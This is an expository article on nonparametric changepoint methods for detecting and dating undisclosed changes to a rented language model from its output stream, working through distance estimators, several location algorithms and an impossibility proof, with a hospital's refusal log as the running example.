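# Detecting undisclosed changes in a deployed language model with changepoint methods that do not assume independent samples

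## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Changepoint analysis is the branch of statistics concerned with finding where in a time-ordered record the source of the data changed. The source here is a large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most users don't have a copy of the model. They send text to a company's servers and receive text back, through a chat application or an API (an interface that lets one program call another), and the company can change what runs on those servers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out that API users have no guarantee that the model stays the same.

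Suppose a hospital has built an advice line on a model it rents from a company, and has kept every response since January. By June the staff suspect that the model declines more questions than it used to. The hospital cannot inspect the model and has only the output stream, meaning the model's responses in order of time, or numbers computed from them. It wants to use that stream to learn whether and when the company made an undisclosed update. An undisclosed update is any unannounced change to the model, or to the system around it, that alters the outputs. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention others in the hospital's position: researchers who need to reproduce an experiment, and regulators who assess a model once and then assume that the API keeps serving it.

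The examples below all use the simplest stream the hospital could compute, which has a 1 for each time the model refused and a 0 for each time it answered.

### From prompt to response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far (the prompt, plus whatever the model has already written), it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities:

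p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how widely the probability is spread across tokens. The software usually samples the next token, meaning it draws one at random with these probabilities, then appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each token affects the choice of later tokens, so one early difference can change the rest of the response.

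Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe a toy customer-service model with four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which give probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9% at temperature 1. Raising the temperature to 2, with nothing else changed, roughly quadruples the chance of a denial to 7.9%, while lowering it to 0.5 reduces that chance to 0.1%. As the temperature falls towards zero, the procedure approaches greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

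Because the model samples its answers randomly, two different answers to the same question are not evidence of an update. Detecting an update requires looking at how often each kind of answer appears and in what order.

### What a provider can alter

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and every score depends on them. A provider can train them further (fine-tuning), delete some of them (pruning) or swap in another model. It can also save money by storing the same weights at lower numerical precision (quantization). Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that providers may serve quantized or fine-tuned variants without telling users, who lack the weights and, in most cases, even the raw scores that would expose the substitution.

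The numerical precision used during calculation can also affect a model's output. The common bf16 format stores the digits of a number in seven bits, which gives two or three significant decimal digits. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which switching between bf16 and a 32-bit format changed reasoning models' responses and accuracy under greedy decoding. Changing the number and type of graphics processors (GPUs) had the same kind of effect.

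The provider usually places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user may never see, before the user's text. Product settings also affect the model's responses, such as how long it reasons by default and how much of its earlier reasoning stays in the conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed all three in its coding tool in spring 2026 but not in its API, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. An outsider who tested only the API would not have detected these changes.

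Routing also determines which machine, and sometimes which model, answers a request. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that some providers may switch to lighter models at peak hours, or serve different variants for different kinds of query. A model name can also be an alias. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, gpt-5.6 is an alias that sends requests to gpt-5.6-sol, and a provider can later point an alias to a different model. Anthropic says that from its 4.6 generation on, each model name refers to one fixed snapshot whose weights and configuration it does not update. The short names of its older models move to the newest dated snapshot.

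A change can also affect only a small fraction of requests. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it weakened answers about building frontier AI systems by modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that shift the model's internal state) or light fine-tuning. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The policy was public, but users could not see when it was applied to their requests. Researchers protested, and Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to another model.

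The last layer is the serving software, which groups requests, does the arithmetic and draws the tokens, along with the compilers and chips it depends on. Changes to this layer can alter outputs unintentionally. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one case, in which a rewrite of sampling code exposed a compiler bug. OpenAI gives outsiders a partial view of this layer through a "system fingerprint", an identifier returned with a response. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* explains that the fingerprint changes when the company updates the numerical configuration of its servers, perhaps a few times a year.

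### Two kinds of stream

The hospital's log holds responses to ordinary users. These are the responses people act on, which makes them highly relevant, but the questions vary and the mix of questions can shift.

A fixed probe avoids that because the outsider sends the same prompt repeatedly, so the input cannot change. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record its log probability (the logarithm of the probability the model gave it) along with those of the most likely alternatives. About 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For services that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* proposes searching for "border inputs", prompts for which even a tiny change to the model can shift the distribution of replies dramatically.

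Fixed probes can also miss some changes. A one-letter prompt such as "x" has a fair chance of detecting fine-tuning or quantization, which typically change all the weights, but it will miss a rule that reroutes only questions about virology. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the probes and treat them differently, so Zhu and colleagues design queries without a detectable pattern.

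### Processes, stationarity and changepoints

In statistics, a process is a source of random sequences. Its process distribution gives the probability of every finite pattern, such as 1, 01 or 11010, at every position. The refusal rate is only one of these probabilities, so two processes can have the same refusal rate and still differ. For example, suppose each digit in an independent stream is a fair coin toss, while in a sticky stream the first digit is a fair toss and each later digit repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. Both streams have a refusal rate of 50%, but the pattern 11 has probability 25% in the independent stream and 45% in the sticky one.

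A process is stationary if shifting it in time leaves all these probabilities unchanged. For example, the pattern 11 must be as likely at positions 5 and 6 as at positions 5,005 and 5,006. *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (Ryabko, 2019) informally describes this as the time index carrying no information. A stationary stream can still have long runs of refusals and long runs of answers, as the sticky stream does. A stream whose refusal probability rises gradually from 2% in January to 5% in June is not stationary.

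A stationary process is ergodic if the frequency of every finite pattern in a single sequence converges to that pattern's probability. Suppose that on launch day the provider tosses a fair coin to choose between a strict model that refuses 10% of the time and a lenient one that refuses 1% of the time, installs the chosen model, and never changes it. This process is stationary but not ergodic, because the probability of a refusal before the toss is 5.5%, while the refusal rate in any one log converges to either 10% or 1%. The lack of ergodicity matters little in practice, because every stationary process is a mixture of stationary ergodic ones. Anyone monitoring a single stationary stream is therefore in effect observing an ergodic process, which in this example is either the strict model or the lenient one.

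Ryabko also works with a looser condition than stationarity, called asymptotic mean stationarity, which requires only that a process's pattern frequencies converge in the long run. For example, a log might open with a week in which the model refused everything, followed by a stationary stream. The whole log is not stationary because the probability of a refusal depends on position, but the first week's effect on the frequencies shrinks to zero as the log grows.

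None of these conditions limits how slowly the frequencies converge, but mixing with a specified rate does. A process is mixing if samples become nearly independent as the distance between them grows. In the sticky stream, the correlation between two digits k places apart is 0.8 to the power k, or about 0.11 at ten places and 0.00001 at fifty. With such a rate, a statistician can bound the error for a log of a given length. However, Ryabko argues that no test can verify a mixing assumption against a general alternative such as stationarity, and it is hard to judge by eye whether data satisfy such an assumption.

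Long-range dependence is dependence between distant samples that fades slowly or not at all. Assumptions about mixing rates usually exclude it. For example, if refusals come in runs, most of them ten responses long but a few ten thousand, one refusal remains informative about responses much later in the log. An extreme case is a stream that strictly alternates between 0 and 1 after a random first digit. This stream is stationary and ergodic, yet any one digit determines all the others.

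A changepoint is the position where a segment from one process ends and one from a different process begins. If the first 6,000 of the hospital log's 10,000 entries come from the independent stream and the rest from the sticky one, the changepoint is at 6,000. Comparing average refusal rates would not detect it. Khaleghi and Zierahn (2021) define the problem to include such changes in *PyChEst*, a paper on a software package for detecting them. They require each segment to be stationary and ergodic, which makes the whole sequence piecewise stationary, but place no further limit on the dependence within a segment. Segments that are not neighbours may share a process, as happens when a provider rolls an update back.

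### Why independence is doubtful

Much of the literature on changepoints assumes that the samples within a segment are independent. This is hard to believe for the responses of a served model. The turns of one conversation share a topic and a history, so a user who rephrases a question after a refusal is more likely than another user to be refused. Users also arrive in bursts, such as when a class gets an assignment or a news story breaks, and many of them ask similar questions.

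The serving system also adds dependence between responses. Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", meaning that once a server has handled a request, the same server is likely to handle the follow-ups, even if the first request was misrouted. Servers also process requests from many users together, in batches. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, explains how this affects a model's output. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result. The usual routines choose that order partly by the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores at different moments, which can change the token chosen when two are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times with the temperature at zero and got 80 different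 responses. Because a server's load tends to be similar from one minute to the next, responses collected close together can be affected in similar ways.

In the sticky stream, the variance of the average over a long window is nine times what it would be with independent digits, so 900 responses give the hospital about as much information as 100 independent ones would. A test of the refusal rate that wrongly assumes independence and is set to a 5% risk of false alarm would raise one about half the time.

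### Locating, deciding, raising an alarm

People use "change detection" for three different tasks. One is to locate a change that the outsider already knows about. For example, the provider admits to an update some time in spring, and the hospital wants the date. The method estimates the change's position in the log, and it is usually expected to be consistent, meaning that its error as a fraction of the log's length goes to zero as the log grows. An estimate that is off by 1,000 responses in a log of a million has an error of 0.1%.

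Another job is to decide whether the log contains a change at all. This is harder than locating a change, even though the answer is only yes or no, and for stationary ergodic segments in general no method can do it, however long the log. A typical locating method returns the point at which the data before and after look most different. Every log has such a point, even one in which nothing changed, so the method's output estimates the date of a change if there was one, but is not evidence that there was.

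The remaining task is to raise an alarm while data are still arriving. The outsider wants to learn of a change as soon as possible but must balance speed against false alarms. Khaleghi and Zierahn distinguish this online problem from their own retrospective one, in which the log is complete and the method can use all the data on both sides of a candidate position. The term "detection" is ambiguous, because Ryabko uses "change-point detection" for deciding whether a change exists, while Khaleghi and Zierahn use "online changepoint detection" for raising the alarm.

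### A changed stream and a changed model

A changepoint is a change in the stream, and the hospital needs a further argument to conclude that the model changed. Suppose 2% of its callers ask about drug doses, and the model refuses half of those questions and 1% of all others. The overall refusal rate is about 2%. If a new ward joins the service and the share of dosage questions rises to 10%, the refusal rate rises to 5.9% even though the model has not changed. The rate would also rise to 5.9% if the callers stayed the same but the provider made the model stricter, so that it refused 5% of the other questions. To distinguish these cases, the hospital would have to examine the questions as well as the refusal rates, or run a fixed probe alongside. It would also have to check that its own rule for counting a response as a refusal had not changed.

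A model can also change without affecting the outputs being monitored. For example, a provider can retrain a model to write better poetry without changing how it refuses medical questions. When the answers to a fixed probe do change, the change does not identify its cause. Chauvin and colleagues count any systematic shift in an API's output distribution as a change, whether it comes from new weights or different GPUs, and do not try to distinguish these causes.

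## Proofs that changes can be located without assuming independence

Most general-purpose methods for locating a change treat every position in the log as a possible changepoint, compute a statistic for the data before and after it, and choose the position where the two values differ most. The simplest statistic is the average, which for the hospital's log is the refusal rate. The average misses any change that leaves the refusal rate the same, as the example of the independent and sticky streams showed.

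By the mid-1990s, statisticians could locate changes without assuming independence, but only changes in the distribution of individual values. Khaleghi's 2013 doctoral thesis, *Sur quelques problèmes non-supervisés impliquant des séries temporelles hautement dépendantes*, reviews this work. In 1993, Carlstein and Lele proposed a consistent estimator for a single such change between two stationary ergodic processes. In 1995, Giraitis, Leipus and Surgailis proposed an estimator for such a change in dependent data that need not be mixing, but it relies on knowing how fast its statistic converges. In a stream of 0s and 1s that records refusals, the refusal rate determines the distribution of individual values, so neither estimator could find a change that affects only the order of the refusals.

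Comparing pairs, triples or longer patterns would reveal such a change. Brodsky and Darkhovsky argued in 1993 that any change in a process shifts the average frequency of some pattern, which would reduce the general problem to the simple one. But the analyst does not know which pattern to watch, and Khaleghi warns that directly pooling the estimates from all of them would let the errors grow out of control. In *Nonparametric Statistical Inference for Ergodic Processes*, Ryabko and Ryabko (2010) found a way to use all the patterns at once by giving the longer ones less weight.

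### Measuring the distance between two processes

For streams of 0s and 1s, the distributional distance between two process distributions ρ and ρ′ is

d(ρ, ρ′) = Σ_m w_m Σ_B |ρ(B) − ρ′(B)|

The inner sum runs over all patterns B of length m, and ρ(B) is the probability that the process ρ produces B at a given position. The outer sum runs over all lengths, weighting each by w_m. The weights can be any positive numbers with a finite sum. *Nonparametric multiple change point estimation in highly dependent time series* (Khaleghi and Ryabko, 2016) uses w_m = 1/(m(m + 1)), which gives 1/2 for single symbols, 1/6 for pairs and 1/12 for triples, and adds up to 1 over all lengths. The distance is zero only if every pattern has the same probability under both processes, which means they are the same process.

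As an example, compare fair coin flips with the strictly alternating stream whose first digit is random. Single symbols do not distinguish them, since 0 and 1 each have probability 1/2 in both. Among pairs, the alternating stream produces 01 and 10 with probability 1/2 each and never produces 00 or 11, while the coin produces all four with probability 1/4. Each pair therefore differs by 1/4, for a total of 1. Among triples, the alternating stream produces only 010 and 101, each with probability 1/2, and the coin gives all eight triples probability 1/8. Two triples differ by 3/8 and six by 1/8, for a total of 1.5. With the weights above, the distance up to length three is

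(1/2 × 0) + (1/6 × 1) + (1/12 × 1.5) ≈ 0.29

Longer patterns add more, because a long run of coin flips almost never alternates perfectly. Over all lengths the distance comes to about 0.77.

The analyst has to estimate the probabilities from the log, using the frequency of each pattern. A pattern's frequency is the number of times it occurs divided by the number of positions where it could start. In the sequence 0110100, the pair 01 occurs at two of six possible positions, so its frequency is 1/3. Replacing every probability in the formula with the matching frequency gives an estimated distance between two logs, or between two parts of the same log.

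Ryabko and Ryabko prove that this estimate converges to the true distance whenever both logs come from stationary ergodic processes. Because the weights have a finite sum, for any tolerance there is a length beyond which all the remaining patterns together contribute less than half the tolerance to the error. Only finitely many shorter patterns remain. Ergodicity guarantees that the frequency of each one converges to its probability, so once the logs are long enough, the combined error from these patterns is also below half the tolerance. The argument does not depend on how quickly the frequencies converge, so it needs no assumption about mixing.

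Although the formula has infinitely many terms, a computer needs only a few of them. Khaleghi recommends stopping at patterns of length log n, where n is the number of entries. With base-2 logarithms, that is about 13 for a log of 10,000 entries. The frequencies of much longer patterns are useless as estimates and only add noise. For example, a particular run of 20 coin flips has a probability of about one in a million, so in a log of that size most such runs never occur and a few occur once. With this limit, the time to compute one distance grows only slightly faster than the length of the log.

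The same method works for numbers such as log probabilities. The analyst divides the range of values into intervals, treats each interval as a symbol, and repeats the calculation with progressively smaller intervals, which receive less weight. For pairs of values the intervals become squares, and for triples they become cubes.

The proofs rely on an estimated distance that shrinks to zero as two sequences produced by the same process grow longer. The estimated distributional distance does this, but more familiar measures, such as the Hamming distance, do not. The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two sequences disagree, and two logs of fair coin flips disagree at about half their positions however long they are.

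### Locating a single change

Suppose a log of 10,000 responses has one changepoint, at response 4,000. The responses before it come from a process ρ and those after it from a different process ρ′. Let θ be the changepoint's position as a fraction of the log, here 0.4. The estimator of Ryabko and Ryabko splits the log at each trial position t, estimates the distance between the two sides, and returns the t where that estimate is largest.

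To see why this works, take a split that comes too early, with t below θ. The left side contains only ρ. The right side contains a stretch of ρ of length θ − t, followed by all of ρ′, which has length 1 − θ. In a long log, the frequency of a pattern B on the right side is therefore close to

[(θ − t) ρ(B) + (1 − θ) ρ′(B)] / (1 − t)

A few occurrences of B straddle the changepoint and belong to neither process, but a pattern of length m can do so at no more than m − 1 positions, and their share of the log shrinks to zero. Subtracting the expression from ρ(B), the frequency on the left, gives

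(1 − θ)/(1 − t) × [ρ(B) − ρ′(B)]

The factor in front is the same for every pattern, so it carries over to the weighted sum, and the distance between the two sides tends to (1 − θ)/(1 − t) times d, where d is the distance between ρ and ρ′. If the split comes too late, the right side is pure ρ′ and the left side is a mixture, and the same calculation gives a limit of θ/t times d.

Both factors equal 1 when t = θ and are smaller everywhere else, because a misplaced split mixes the two processes on one side and makes the two sides more alike. With the changepoint at θ = 0.4, a split at 0.2 gives (0.6/0.8)d = 0.75d, a split at 0.4 gives the full d, and a split at 0.7 gives (0.4/0.7)d ≈ 0.57d.

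In a finite log, the estimated distances fluctuate around this curve. But for any margin of error, the curve outside the margin is below the peak by at least a fixed amount, and once the log is long enough, the fluctuations are smaller than that amount. Ryabko and Ryabko conclude that the error in the estimated position, as a fraction of the log's length, goes to zero with probability 1.

According to the formula, moving the split from 0.4 to 0.39 lowers the distance by only about 1.6%. To date an update to within 100 responses in this log, the hospital would need the fluctuations to be about that small or smaller. After a subtle update, d itself would be small, so 1.6% of it would be very little. The theorem holds however close the two processes are, but the log required may be extremely long.

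Splits near the ends of the log cause a separate problem. Suppose the log begins with the alternating stream and later changes to coin flips, and consider a split after the first response. The left side contains only one symbol, so that symbol's frequency is 100% on the left and about 50% on the right. Longer patterns cannot occur on the left, so their frequencies there are zero. The estimated distance between the two sides is about 1, which is more than the distance of 0.77 between the two processes. To avoid such errors, Ryabko and Ryabko exclude splits within a margin at each end of the log. The analyst has to choose the margins so that the changepoint lies between them.

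### Several changes

A log that covers several months may contain more than one update, which makes it less effective to compare everything before a split with everything after it. Suppose the provider introduces an update halfway through the log and rolls it back after a further 5%. The distance between the two sides is largest when the split is at the start of the update. The left side then contains only the old process, but the right side is also 90% old process, so the distance is only a tenth of d. Fluctuations that would be harmless in the single-change problem could easily hide such a low peak.

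Khaleghi and Ryabko therefore work with shorter stretches of the log, using two operations. The first is a score, the estimated distance between the first and second halves of a stretch. As the log grows, the score shrinks to zero if the whole stretch comes from one process, but stays above some positive number if the stretch contains one changepoint away from its ends. The score can also shrink to zero when a stretch contains two changepoints, because an update and a rollback placed symmetrically around the middle leave both halves with the same mixture.

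The other operation searches locally for the changepoint. It applies the single-change estimator to a stretch of data plus a fixed margin on either side, but tries only splits within the stretch. Each side of every split then contains at least the margin, which removes the problem with splits near the ends.

These operations would be enough if the analyst knew which stretches contained exactly one changepoint. Khaleghi and Ryabko's three algorithms differ in how they work without that knowledge and in what the analyst must supply instead. In general, no method can determine the number of changes from the log alone, so each algorithm either leaves that number undetermined or needs outside information to determine it. In the table, n is the length of the log and κ (kappa) is the number of changes. The computing times omit factors that grow no faster than a power of log n.

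| Algorithm | What the analyst supplies | What it returns | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| List estimator (2012) | A lower bound on segment length | A ranked list of candidate changepoints | n² |
| Clustering method (2014) | A lower bound on segment length and the number of distinct processes | The number of changes and their positions | n² |
| Multi-grid method (2016) | The number of changes | Their positions | κ²n² |

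The n² comes from computing a distance for every possible split in the local search, where each distance takes time roughly proportional to n. A log ten times as long therefore takes a little over a hundred times as long to process.

### A ranked list of candidates

Khaleghi and Ryabko, in *Locating Changes in Highly Dependent Data with Unknown Number of Change Points*, ask the analyst for a number λ (lambda) such that every segment takes up at least that fraction of the log. Suppose the hospital has 12,000 responses and is willing to assume that no version of the model served fewer than 1,200 of them, so that λ = 0.1. The list estimator then takes four steps:

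1. Divide the log into cells a third as long as the shortest allowed segment, which here means 400 responses. Do this twice, with the two grids starting at slightly different positions.
2. Score each cell by comparing its first 200 responses with its last 200.
3. Run the local search in each cell, with a margin of one cell on either side, to obtain one candidate changepoint per cell.
4. Put the candidate from the highest-scoring cell at the top of the list and delete all other candidates within 600 responses of it. Repeat with the candidates that remain until there are none left.

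Any three neighbouring cells cover 1,200 responses, so they contain at most one changepoint for the local search to find. The second grid is needed because a changepoint can fall exactly on the boundary between two cells. Each cell then contains data from a single process and scores close to zero, but the changepoint falls inside a cell of the other grid. The last step deletes duplicates, since both grids can produce a candidate for the same change.

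By the theorem, if λ is a valid lower bound and the log contains κ changes, the first κ entries in the list converge to the true changepoints. Cells with a changepoint keep a positive score while all other scores shrink to zero, so the genuine candidates eventually move to the top, but the list does not show how many of them there are.

Khaleghi and Zierahn illustrate this with their software package. They generated 8,000 independent 0s and 1s, in which the probability of a 1 was 0.2 for the first 2,000 entries, 0.7 for the next 4,500 and 0.2 for the last 1,500. With a lower bound of 0.125, the list estimator returned 1,997, 6,502 and 4,572, in that order. The first two are within three entries of the true changes, at 2,000 and 6,500. The third does not correspond to a change, and was returned because the algorithm keeps adding candidates until none are left.

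Khaleghi suggests that an expert go through the list from the top and stop at the first candidate that does not correspond to a real change. The hospital's staff could do this by reading the responses on either side of each candidate date, which would be much less work than reading the whole log. However, the decision to stop would rest on their judgement, not on the theorem.

### Removing false candidates by clustering

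The analyst may know how many different processes produced the log without knowing how often they alternated. Khaleghi and Ryabko (2014) show in *Asymptotically consistent estimation of the number of change points* that knowing this number, m, is enough to remove the false candidates. When an update is rolled back, for instance, m = 2 because the log contains two changes but only two processes, the old model's and the new one's. A hospital might know m if the provider admitted serving two versions since January but did not say when.

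The algorithm first runs the list estimator, so it also needs the lower bound λ. It sorts the candidates by time and cuts the log at each one. In Khaleghi and Zierahn's example, this gives four pieces. The first and last consist almost entirely of data with a probability of 0.2, and the middle two of data with a probability of 0.7.

The algorithm next sorts the pieces into m clusters. It makes the first piece the centre of one cluster and the piece farthest from it in distributional distance the centre of another. In the example, this second centre is one of the two middle pieces. If m were larger, the algorithm would keep choosing the piece farthest from its nearest existing centre until it had m centres. Each remaining piece joins the cluster with the closest centre. In the example, the four pieces belong, in order of time, to clusters 1, 2, 2 and 1.

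Finally, the algorithm deletes every candidate that separates two pieces from the same cluster. It deletes the candidate at 4,572 because that candidate lies between two pieces from cluster 2. Khaleghi and Zierahn's package returned 1,997 and 6,502 when they set the number of processes to two.

Knowing m helps because the algorithm then does not have to determine whether a distance is zero. Two pieces from the same process almost never have exactly the same frequencies, so without m the algorithm would need a threshold below which a difference counts as noise. Setting that threshold requires knowing how quickly frequencies converge, which stationarity and ergodicity do not determine. With m given, the algorithm only has to compare distances with one another, because in a long enough log, pieces from the same process are closer together than pieces from different ones.

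The candidate changepoints are slightly off, so a piece may contain a little data from the neighbouring segment. Khaleghi and Ryabko prove that the fraction of such data in each piece shrinks to zero, so each piece ends up in the right cluster.

The result depends on m being correct. If the analyst sets m = 2 for a log in which nothing changed, the algorithm still chooses two centres and may report changes between pieces that differ only by chance. If the analyst sets m = 1, all the pieces join one cluster and the algorithm reports no changes, whatever the log contains. The method therefore cannot provide evidence that a change occurred, but it can count and date the changes if the analyst already knows there were some.

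### Averaging over many grids

The multi-grid method in Khaleghi and Ryabko's 2016 paper is for an analyst who knows the number of changes but has no lower bound on segment length. For example, a provider might say that it made two changes during the spring but not whether they were days or months apart. The analyst then cannot tell how short the grid cells must be to keep any cell from containing two changepoints.

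The algorithm tries many cell sizes, each a third of a candidate length for the shortest segment. The candidate lengths are half the log, a quarter, an eighth and so on. For each cell size, the algorithm lays out κ + 1 grids with different starting positions. In each grid, it runs the local search in the κ cells with the highest scores, which gives one full set of estimates. The final answer is a weighted average of all these sets.

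The method then works only if it gives the bad grids little weight. To rate a grid, the algorithm groups its cells into blocks of three and finds the κth highest block score. It repeats this for all three ways of grouping the cells and keeps the lowest result.

Suppose the log has two changes, at 40% and 50% of its length. When the guess is a quarter, each block covers a quarter of the log, and at least one of the three groupings puts both changepoints in the same block. Every other block in that grouping contains data from a single process, so the second-highest score shrinks to zero. The grid's weight also shrinks to zero, which removes its estimates from the average.

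The same rating removes grids in which a changepoint falls exactly on a boundary. Each changepoint can fall on a boundary for at most one of the κ + 1 starting positions, so every sufficiently small guess leaves at least one usable grid. If the guess is very small, though, the cells contain too few responses for reliable frequencies. The algorithm multiplies each grid's weight by a factor that halves with every new guess, so the finest grids have little influence.

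In this way the average comes to depend mainly on grids whose cells are short enough to separate the changes and long enough to give good estimates, although the algorithm never identifies those grids explicitly. Khaleghi and Ryabko prove that all κ estimates converge to the true changepoints. If the analyst enters the wrong number of changes, the theorem no longer applies, and they warn in an earlier paper that the estimates can then be arbitrarily bad.

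### What the proofs require

All three algorithms assume that the log is piecewise stationary with ergodic segments, but they allow any form of dependence within a segment. They also allow the segments to depend on one another, whereas the original result of Ryabko and Ryabko assumed that the data before and after the change were independent. This matters for a deployed model because a conversation that starts before an update may continue after it.

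The processes also need not differ in their refusal rates, or in the frequencies of patterns up to any particular length. In a finite log, though, an analyst who follows the advice to stop at length log n cannot detect a change that shows up only in longer patterns. Detecting a change that first appears in patterns of length 20 would take a log of about a million entries.

The theorem also requires every segment to take up a fixed fraction of the log as the log grows. It concerns logs of different lengths whose changepoints lie at the same relative positions, such as 40% and 70%. A busier service that collected more responses between the same two dates would match this more closely than a log extended day by day. If the hospital kept recording for years, a version of the model that had served only 500 responses would take up an ever smaller share of the log, and Khaleghi and Ryabko point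 out that consistency is then impossible in this setting.

For the same reason, the theorems do not cover a provider that switches to a lighter model every evening. A longer log contains more changes, but each segment is still one evening long.

The algorithms are also retrospective. They can date a March update once the hospital has enough responses from April and May, but they do not raise an alarm on the day it happens.

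The theorems do not establish how long a log has to be. Frequencies can converge arbitrarily slowly in a stationary ergodic process, so no guarantee such as "within 200 responses, with 95% confidence" can hold for all such processes. Khaleghi and Ryabko regard this as a trade-off for methods that apply very widely. In their 2014 paper they conjecture, but do not prove, that the clustering method is close to optimal even under stricter assumptions, such as independence.

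### Frequencies that converge without stationarity

The proofs use stationarity and ergodicity only to ensure that the frequency of every pattern converges. The single-change derivation needs this convergence for the data on each side of a split. The algorithms for several changes also need it for stretches in the middle of a segment, and Khaleghi and Ryabko obtain it by subtraction. The number of times a pattern occurs between entries 4,000 and 6,000 of a segment is its count in the first 6,000 entries minus its count in the first 4,000, apart from a few occurrences at the boundary. If the frequencies measured from the start of the segment converge, the frequency in the middle stretch also converges, provided that the stretch takes up a fixed fraction of the log.

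However, subtraction can multiply the error in each of the two frequencies by as much as 30 in a cell that makes up a thirtieth of the log. This is one reason why a very cautious lower bound on segment length, which makes the cells short, requires a longer log before the scores become reliable.

Khaleghi and Ryabko extend their theorem, with two added conditions, to asymptotically mean stationary processes, which are defined by the convergence of frequencies, because their proofs need only that convergence. The first condition, the counterpart of ergodicity, is that the frequencies converge to fixed numbers that do not vary from one log to another. The second is that the long-run frequencies before and after a change differ.

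This extension allows for events and patterns in real logs that violate strict stationarity. Outages or bursts of strange requests can occur anywhere in a segment, as long as their share of the log goes to zero as the log grows. Frequencies can also converge when user traffic repeats the same pattern every day, even though the probability of a refusal then depends on the hour.

The extension also covers gradual changes. A provider may send a growing share of requests to a new version over several hours, during which the log contains a changing mixture of two processes and is not stationary. Khaleghi and Ryabko allow a transition of any form between two segments, provided that its length becomes negligible relative to the length of the log as the log grows. A transition that affects 200 responses out of a million can shift the estimated changepoint only slightly. The theorem does not cover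 a refusal rate that rises steadily from January to June, because that transition takes up the whole log, however many responses the hospital collects.

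## Proofs that no method can tell in general whether a change happened

The algorithms that locate changes require knowing that the log contains some, which the hospital may not know. If it can assume only that each segment of its log is stationary and ergodic, no method can reliably decide whether the provider altered the model, however many responses the hospital collects. The proof concerns a slightly different problem, in which the hospital has one log from January and another from June and wants to know whether the same process produced both.

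### The theorem

Ryabko (2008), in *An impossibility result for process discrimination*, considers two streams of 0s and 1s from processes that run independently of each other. A discrimination procedure is any rule that takes the first n entries of each stream and returns 0 for "same process" or 1 for "different processes". Write D_n for this answer. Its expected value E D_n is the probability that the procedure answers "different". The procedure is asymptotically correct for a class of processes if, for every pair ρ and ρ′ in the class,

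E D_n → 0 when ρ = ρ′, and E D_n → 1 when ρ ≠ ρ′

as n grows. This is a weak requirement. It sets no deadline, and it lets the procedure go on making mistakes forever as long as their probability shrinks to zero. Ryabko proves that no procedure meets it for the class of B-processes. All B-processes are stationary and ergodic, so no procedure meets it for stationary ergodic processes in general either.

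The definition of a B-process uses a distance called d-bar. The d-bar distance between two processes is the smallest share of positions at which their outputs can be made to disagree by linking their random choices, without changing the distribution of either process. For example, two streams of independent responses with refusal rates of 2% and 5% have a d-bar distance of 0.03. If they share a new random number between 0 and 1 at each position, and the first refuses when it is below 0.02 and the second when it is below 0.05, they disagree 3% of the time, and no other way of linking them gives less disagreement.

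In a k-step Markov process, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the previous k symbols. B-processes are the stationary ergodic k-step Markov processes, for any k, that do not cycle with a fixed period, together with every process that they approximate arbitrarily well in d-bar distance. The independent and sticky streams are B-processes, but the strictly alternating stream is not, because it repeats with period two. Every B-process is mixing, though at no particular rate, so the theorem still applies if an analyst assumes mixing without a rate.

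Ornstein and Weiss suggested in 1990 that no effective method can tell whether two processes are the same or different outside the class of B-processes. Ryabko points out that their example showed only that nobody can consistently estimate the d-bar distance outside that class. For B-processes, Ornstein and Weiss did construct a consistent estimator of the distance. The distance is zero only when the two processes are the same, but an estimate that converges to it does not settle whether it is zero.

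The same proof applies to the simpler question of whether two streams contain the same long-run share of 0s, so the difficulty is not limited to unusual changes in the order of responses. In this general setting, the hospital cannot even reliably decide whether the refusal rate differed between January and June.

### How the proof works

The proof assumes that a correct procedure D exists and constructs a process on which D fails. The process has a hidden counter. At each step the counter drops back to 0 with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes up by one, so it spends 90% of its time at 0, 9% at 1, 0.9% at 2, and so on. The counter very rarely reaches high levels, and the construction puts the process's unexpected behavior there.

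1. Let the process output a 1 at every level. Two runs of it are then identical, so D must come to answer "same". At some length t₀, its probability of answering "different" is below 10%.
2. Choose a level so high that a counter starting from 0 cannot reach it within t₀ steps. Define an "up" process that outputs 0s above this level, and a "down" process that outputs 1s everywhere. These are different processes, so at some greater length t₁, D must answer "different" with probability above 90%.
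3. Merge the two into one process with a hidden switch. A fair coin sets the switch to up or down, and the setting lasts until the counter climbs to a second level, which it cannot reach within t₁ steps. There a new toss resets the switch. Two independent runs start with opposite settings half of the time. When they do, D receives the same data at length t₁ as it would from the up and down processes, and answers "different".
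4. Over a much longer time, many resets give both runs the same mixture of settings. Since one stationary ergodic process produced both, D must return to "same" by some length t₂. Now add another switch above a level that the counter cannot reach within t₂ steps, and repeat.

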